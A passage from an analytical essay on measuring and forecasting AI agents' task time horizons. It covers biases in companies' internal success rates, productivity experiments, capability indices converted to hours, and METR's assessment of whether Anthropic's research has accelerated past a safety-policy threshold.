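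Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the reported success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, 60 have a clear outcome, and agents succeed at 30 of those 60. The reported rate is 50%. If they also succeeded at 10 of the 40 unclear tasks, the true rate would be 40%. Agents are usually better at work that is easy to check, so the reported rate seems more likely to be too high than too low. The error would also tend to grow with task length, because a month-long research project may not have a clear result until long after the agent stops.

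OpenAI's September report does not give the classifier's error rate. Random mistakes in judging success would make the improvement look smaller than it was, as with other AI judges.

#### The tasks change along with the agents

The overall success rate on delegated tasks can rise without any improvement in the agents, because researchers change what they delegate as they learn what agents do well. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models and serving them to users. If these were the only two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52%.

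The bias can also go the other way. When agents improve, people may give them harder work, which holds the success rate down. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have clearly started giving it longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated to take more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May, over 70% of users asked for something that would take a person more than an hour.

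Sorting tasks by length removes part of this second bias, since a shift from one-hour to six-hour tasks doesn't affect the rate within either group. It doesn't help if researchers replace an easy three-hour task with an equally long but difficult one. OpenAI cautions that the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't isolate the change in capability, and the direction of the bias is unclear.

OpenAI could reduce the problem by calculating a success rate for each kind of work and combining the rates in March's proportions each time, as statisticians do when they track the price of a fixed basket of goods. It would be even better to save a random sample of tasks, along with the code as it stood at the time, and give the same tasks to each new model. This would turn real work into a benchmark, with the usual risk that later models have seen the answers.

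#### Could this data reach a month?

Real work has a great advantage over most task suites because it includes month-long projects. But the records show individual requests to agents, and a researcher may divide one project into a hundred requests, which then appear as a hundred short tasks. The few researchers who hand over a whole month of work will probably do so because they expect the agent to succeed, so early success rates at that length would be weak evidence of how well agents do month-long work in general.

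Counting only unassisted success also makes less sense for long projects. Suppose an agent needs no intervention on half of the six-hour tasks it completes successfully, and that it needs help at a constant rate. It would then need about 19 interventions in a work-month, and the chance of it needing none would be practically zero. But that is less than one intervention a day over 21 working days, which is no more than many new employees need. An employer would learn much more from a count of the human hours spent on each project.

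Even the amount of help is hard to observe. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when the work required greater expertise. When a scientist asks for nothing more, the answer may have been good, or the scientist may have given up or corrected it by hand.

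Anthropic's index measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, weighting each task by the time a person would need for it. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. Claude's share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August, The Rundown AI reports. A month-long project would count as much as 167 one-hour tasks, so the total doesn't show whether Claude took over one long project or many short tasks. Anthropic would have to publish the share by task length before anyone could use it to judge how long a task Claude can lead.

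### Experiments on productivity

Researchers can avoid the problem of changing tasks by deciding at random when people may use AI. METR did this with experienced open-source developers and found that tasks took them longer with the AI models of early 2025. Its follow-up suggests that newer models speed developers up, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable.

The study lost developers who didn't want to work without AI, and it also lost tasks. Some participants withheld work that they expected AI to speed up, because they might have had to do it without AI. Developers have more reason to do this as AI becomes more useful. Suppose a developer has ten four-hour tasks, and AI cuts five of them to one hour each but doesn't help with the rest. All ten take 40 hours without AI and 25 with it, a speed-up of 1.6. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI helps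 with, the measured speed-up falls to 1.14.

Time records in METR's study were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. They would be even less reliable on month-long projects, where an agent might work for days between messages.

A longer experiment would also require the month-long human comparison again. If completion times varied by the factor of 2.3 described earlier, an evaluator would need about 66 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speed-up. Just the 66 projects done without AI would take 11,000 hours. Comparing two AI models with each other, as METR did in its eight-hour pilot, avoids the need for a group without AI but measures only how much better one model is than the other.

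Asking people how much AI helps them is far cheaper and much less reliable. Anthropic had used a survey of its researchers to argue that a model couldn't replace an entry-level colleague. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the survey results in it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

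The amount of code people produce is easier to count, but it isn't the same as progress. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double their useful output, as a reader pointed out in a discussion of an analysis by Kwa. An eightfold rise in code may just mean people are trying more ideas in code and finding good ones about as often as before.

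METR has also looked for faster progress in the finished models. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's results on clearly defined benchmark tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, though this was not a controlled experiment. Even if so, the speed-up could come from agents finishing thousands of two-hour tasks or from agents carrying out a few month-long projects.

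## Forecasting from proxies when direct measurement runs out

When a task suite becomes too easy to measure agents' time horizons, forecasters can still estimate them from a proxy, a quantity that stands in for success on month-long tasks. The usual proxy is a capability index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Most new models come with benchmark scores, so forecasters can estimate a horizon from an index without anyone writing a long task or timing a person on it. But they have to assume that the relation between index and horizon seen at minutes and hours also holds at a month.

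### Building an index

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve that METR also uses. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The formula does not include how long tasks take humans.

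Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a program to find the values of C, D and α that best reproduced them. The program can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. For example, if a 2023 model and a 2024 model share an easy benchmark, and the 2024 model shares a hard one with a 2025 model, the program can place all three on one scale. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them with WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, while Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in the published index.

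Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, which adds internal benchmarks. METR has an index called MCI, and Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in an appendix to their November report.

### Converting a score into hours

To turn capability into a horizon, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between C and the logarithm of METR's measured 50% horizons. They used about 60% of the models for the fit and kept the rest to check it. The result is

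horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58)

GPT-5's C of 2.65 converts to e^(3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58), or 181 minutes. This falls between METR's measurement of 137 minutes on TH1 and its later figure of 214 minutes on TH1.1.

| Model | C | Converted horizon | Horizon on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 120 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

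The worst of these is off by a factor of 1.6, which is quite good for a number that costs almost nothing.

Forecasting a horizon of one work-month (10,020 minutes, or 167 hours) requires a much longer extrapolation. The formula gives that horizon at a C of 3.74, which is 1.09 above GPT-5. The same score would correspond to 75 hours if the line were 20% flatter from GPT-5 onwards, and to about 370 hours, more than two work-months, if it were 20% steeper. These two estimates differ by a factor of five, even though such a change in slope would be hard to notice among models with horizons of an hour or two.

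Misreading the units can distort a forecast as much as getting the slope wrong. Ho and colleagues extend the trend to a C of about 4.4 in October 2028 and give the horizon as 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. But their formula turns 4.4 into about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 weeks of 40 hours. Their figure is closer to the first, so they seem to have counted 168-hour weeks. If so, 17 weeks means about 17 months of full-time work, but a reader who assumed 40-hour weeks would take it to mean about four months.

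The formula also covers only the 50% horizon. An 80% horizon needs its own fit because the ratio between the two varies. METR first measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), and the model's 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long.

### Four premises

Someone who uses a converted horizon as a forecast relies on four premises:

1. The index tracked horizons wherever researchers measured both.
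2. The relation holds beyond that range.
3. The index has not reached a ceiling of its own.
4. Developers have not trained their models towards the benchmarks in it.

#### Agreement where both exist

The index predicts horizons well, explaining 85% of the variation between models on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average for every model, although it consists of software tasks. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Alexander Barry got a closer fit from AECI, which explained over 99% of the variation in 50% horizons.

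These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. A harder test is whether they speed up together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several growth curves and shows that ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon both accelerated when reasoning models arrived in 2024, which is the best evidence for this premise.

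The measured horizons are uncertain, and their errors carry over to the converted horizons. ErnestScribbler considers it possible that a bias in human times makes every measured horizon 2.3 times too long. If so, every converted horizon will also be 2.3 times too long, and the fit will look just as good.

#### Beyond the measured range

Barry used the AECI fit to predict two models that METR had not yet measured.

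| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

Barry pointed out that TH1.1 couldn't confirm the 50% figures because its tasks were too short. TH2 now allows a rough check. In November, the best public model had a 27-hour horizon on TH2. If that model is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, which is seven months older, the conversion was too high by a factor of at least 1.5.

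TH2's tasks may be harder for their length than TH1.1's, in which case the two numbers are on different scales. Another likely cause is Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. That estimate is at the top of the range, where a single point strongly affects the slope, and METR's correction for errors in task length reduced it to less than eight hours. Either way, an error of 1.5 appeared within two doublings of the last good measurement, and a work-month is almost four doublings from that measurement.

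When ECI launched, Epoch AI estimated that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The theory doesn't imply that this ratio will stay constant, and Epoch AI warns that other quantities need not be linear in ECI. Another flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found among short tasks would change the ratio.

Gregory Lewis raises a more basic objection, that no scale of AI capability has equal units. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 30 to 40. For ECI, treating 130 to 140 as the same gain as 140 to 150 rests on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same logistic curve, stretched or shifted. Other curves could fit the scores about as well. If the curve's shape may differ between benchmarks, we can tell from the scores only which model is better, not by how much. Lewis also notes that people design benchmarks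 to separate the models of the day, so a straight line in ECI may partly reflect that practice. Horizons have the same problem, since treating hours as equal units of capability would make the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 larger than all the progress before it.

The argument is right about the scale, so statements such as "models improved twice as much this year" need the qualifier "on this index". It matters less for converting index scores to another measure, which requires only a stable empirical relation between the two. Even if the index's units are uneven, the conversion is usable wherever that relation has been checked. But nobody has checked it for tasks longer than about a day, and if the units are partly a product of the assumed curve, there is little reason to expect the same relation to hold there.

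#### The index's own ceiling

ECI has no maximum, but each of its benchmarks does. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 95%, and a model two units above scores 99.8%. By the conversion formula, the second model's horizon is 40 times as long, but its score is less than five percentage points higher, so a few faulty questions would hide the difference.

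The index therefore keeps needing new benchmarks that the best models still partly fail. The hardest ones help, though Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which few models have done well. Refitting the index as models improve can also change old scores. The index has a higher ceiling than a single suite because hard short questions are easier to write than month-long tasks. It could then keep rising as models solve very difficult short problems, without providing any evidence about long work.

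#### Training towards the benchmarks

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and that ECI then overestimates their models. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. The choice of benchmarks doesn't seem to affect the scores much. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares ECI with an index built from a different set of benchmarks and reports a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. However, this comparison can't detect a bias that benchmarks generally share.

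WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, gives some reason to suspect such a bias. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that Epoch AI says has not been a focus of recent training. Progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate in 2024, whereas progress on ECI, horizons and a mathematics index did. But there was only about a year of earlier data, so a moderate acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

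If training of this kind raises scores on short coding problems and on METR's tasks by similar amounts, the conversion to METR's scale will still hold, but both scores will become less reliable predictors of how well agents do ordinary work.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared horizons converted from ECI scores with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizons converted from the ECI of matching models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was further off, at 111 and 114 times the internal figures. Naam also converted the best ECI score as of 1 September into a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and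 9 minutes.

Naam concludes that real work is far messier than benchmarks and that forecasters should switch to real-world data now that it exists. Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

#### Is the converted side right?

TH2 allows a check that doesn't use the companies' data. In earlier measurements and in Barry's fit, 80% horizons were four to seven times shorter than 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of 27 hours suggests an 80% horizon of four to seven hours for the best public model. Naam's matched conversion for OpenAI, 33 times 12 minutes or 6.6 hours, is within that range. For a fair comparison, the 26.7-hour figure must also refer to 80% success. If it does, it is four to seven times too long even for METR's own tasks.

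So the ratios of 133 and 177 owe a good deal to the conversion. The ratio of 33 can't be dismissed that way.

#### Whose minutes?

OpenAI's time estimates may assume someone who already knows the project, while METR's times are for newcomers. If so, applying the factor of 5 to 18 from METR's small test converts 12 minutes of OpenAI's time to between 1 and 3.6 hours of METR's, and reduces the ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7. That range includes the factor of two or three that Ryan Greenblatt guessed in the spring for internal tasks at AI companies. The most useful thing to learn for this comparison is whether OpenAI's estimates assume someone familiar with the project.

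#### The critics' points

One of the three criticisms Naam's addendum discusses is that ECI might not be the ideal measure. This criticism is fair, but it matters mainly for the larger ratios, since the matched conversion roughly agrees with METR's measurements.

Anthropic may also be far ahead of the other two companies, which could explain why a conversion for the best available model exceeds what OpenAI sees internally. That lead can't explain the ratio of 33, which compares like with like. Naam uses little Anthropic data and says the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

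The criticism about impossible tasks is the most damaging. People at work sometimes ask for things that are impossible, or that nobody could do from the instructions given, whereas METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours when every task is possible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, it has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which it does only on tasks that take up to 29 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls much less, from 12 hours to eight. If 20% of requests were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

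The choice of 80% also affects the claim about growth. For March and October, OpenAI reported one unassisted success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks and one for four-to-eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through each month's two rates gives these rough horizons:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October value at 80% is close to Naam's 12 minutes. At 80% the horizon barely grew in seven months, but at 50% it doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's 3.6-month trend. A curve based on two points is crude, and the 80% values lie far below its shortest task. Still, the same data can support either "much slower than forecast" or "nearly as fast as forecast", depending on which success rate is used.

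The two sides of Naam's comparison measure different things. One estimates an agent's success on self-contained tasks with a known solution, where task length is the time newcomers need. The other records whether an agent satisfied a real request without help, where a classifier estimated the task length. Naam is still right about the practical mistake, because a manager who reads "80% horizon of six hours" and hands over six-hour jobs will be disappointed much more often than one time in five. The comparison is a good argument against using converted horizons to describe everyday work, but it gives little reason not to use them to predict METR's next measurement.

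### Staff surveys

Companies have based safety decisions on a simpler proxy, the opinion of their own researchers. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its researchers about Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 about Claude Mythos Preview. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

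Sixteen people are too few to represent their colleagues reliably. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and they had all given the same answer, as many as 17% of their colleagues could disagree. A few extreme answers can also skew the averages from such surveys. Anthropic once reported that heavy users of a model estimated their own speed-up at a median of two and a mean above three, so a few very high answers must have pulled up the mean. There is also no formula for converting "I work twice as fast" into a task length.

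### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the most consequential use of an index so far. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's public case for the 1.9-fold acceleration depends on AECI scores since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The second explanation would mean that the fourth premise fails to different degrees for different companies, which would be a problem for anyone who converts their scores with one formula.

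The figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that capabilities must advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who did not work on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true value was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models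 posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold.

An index with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. Changes of pace are also hard to detect in this kind of data. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a constant rate, their method wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time. METR had a year of scores and used a different analysis, so that error rate doesn't apply to its result, but it is a reason to want other evidence.

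Anthropic redacted most of the other evidence, and what remains could have other explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace afterwards, but the unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

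The cause is harder to establish than the pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) offers another reading in a comment written after the assessment. It notes that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistance for that. Anthropic's trend did the same in late 2025, perhaps just because Anthropic began large-scale training of reasoning models later. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, so the disagreement is about what sustains the pace now. METR's reasons on that point are redacted, and AECI can't be used to settle it.

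dprkay reads the recent trend line on METR's chart as rising about 29 points a year. At five points per doubling, Anthropic's horizons would double every 2.1 months, a strange result at the very edge of METR's interval for measured horizons. Unreleased models may be improving faster than public ones, or five points may no longer correspond to a doubling.

Cotra starts from the doubled pace and reasons that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before, since growth in computing power hasn't sped up. If experiments and labour matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive, and about ten times by now because the easy ideas are gone. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, but their figure is a survey answer, so the match only mildly supports either number. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and each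 step adds an assumption to an index that already has several.

Similar disputes have begun over a more technical proxy, the error that OpenAI's models make when predicting text during training. On 24 November, METR published an analysis of a recent acceleration in this measure. The forum user gw replies in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the jump coincides with a model from about March that OpenAI described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's view, METR should have considered this ordinary explanation.

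### What to disclose with a converted horizon

A forecaster who calculates a time horizon from an index score should say so next to the number, because readers can't tell from "40 hours" alone whether it was measured on a task suite or calculated with a formula. The forecaster should also name the task suite behind the measured horizons and the index used, with its date, since Epoch AI refits ECI as scores arrive. The success rate and whether weeks are calendar weeks or work weeks should be stated too, because using 80% affected Naam's comparison and using calendar weeks affected Ho and colleagues' forecast.

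How far a forecast extends beyond the data is more informative than how well the line fits the data. For Barry's estimate of 40 hours for Mythos Preview, it would be enough to write that the longest horizon METR had measured for an Anthropic model was about 12 hours, which is 1.7 doublings short of the estimate. A forecast of a work-month from the same data would be 3.8 doublings beyond that measurement. Giving the results for slopes 20% flatter and 20% steeper takes one more sentence and is more honest than an interval that assumes the fitted line is right.

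Forecasters should also state which evidence the public can't see. An estimate that includes unreleased models or private benchmarks may well be better than one that doesn't, but outsiders can't repeat it, and the company that supplies the data may gain from the answer. Each new measured horizon can be used to test the old conversions. Publishing the predictions in advance, as Barry did, lets forecasters find out how large the errors are before anyone relies on the method for month-long tasks.
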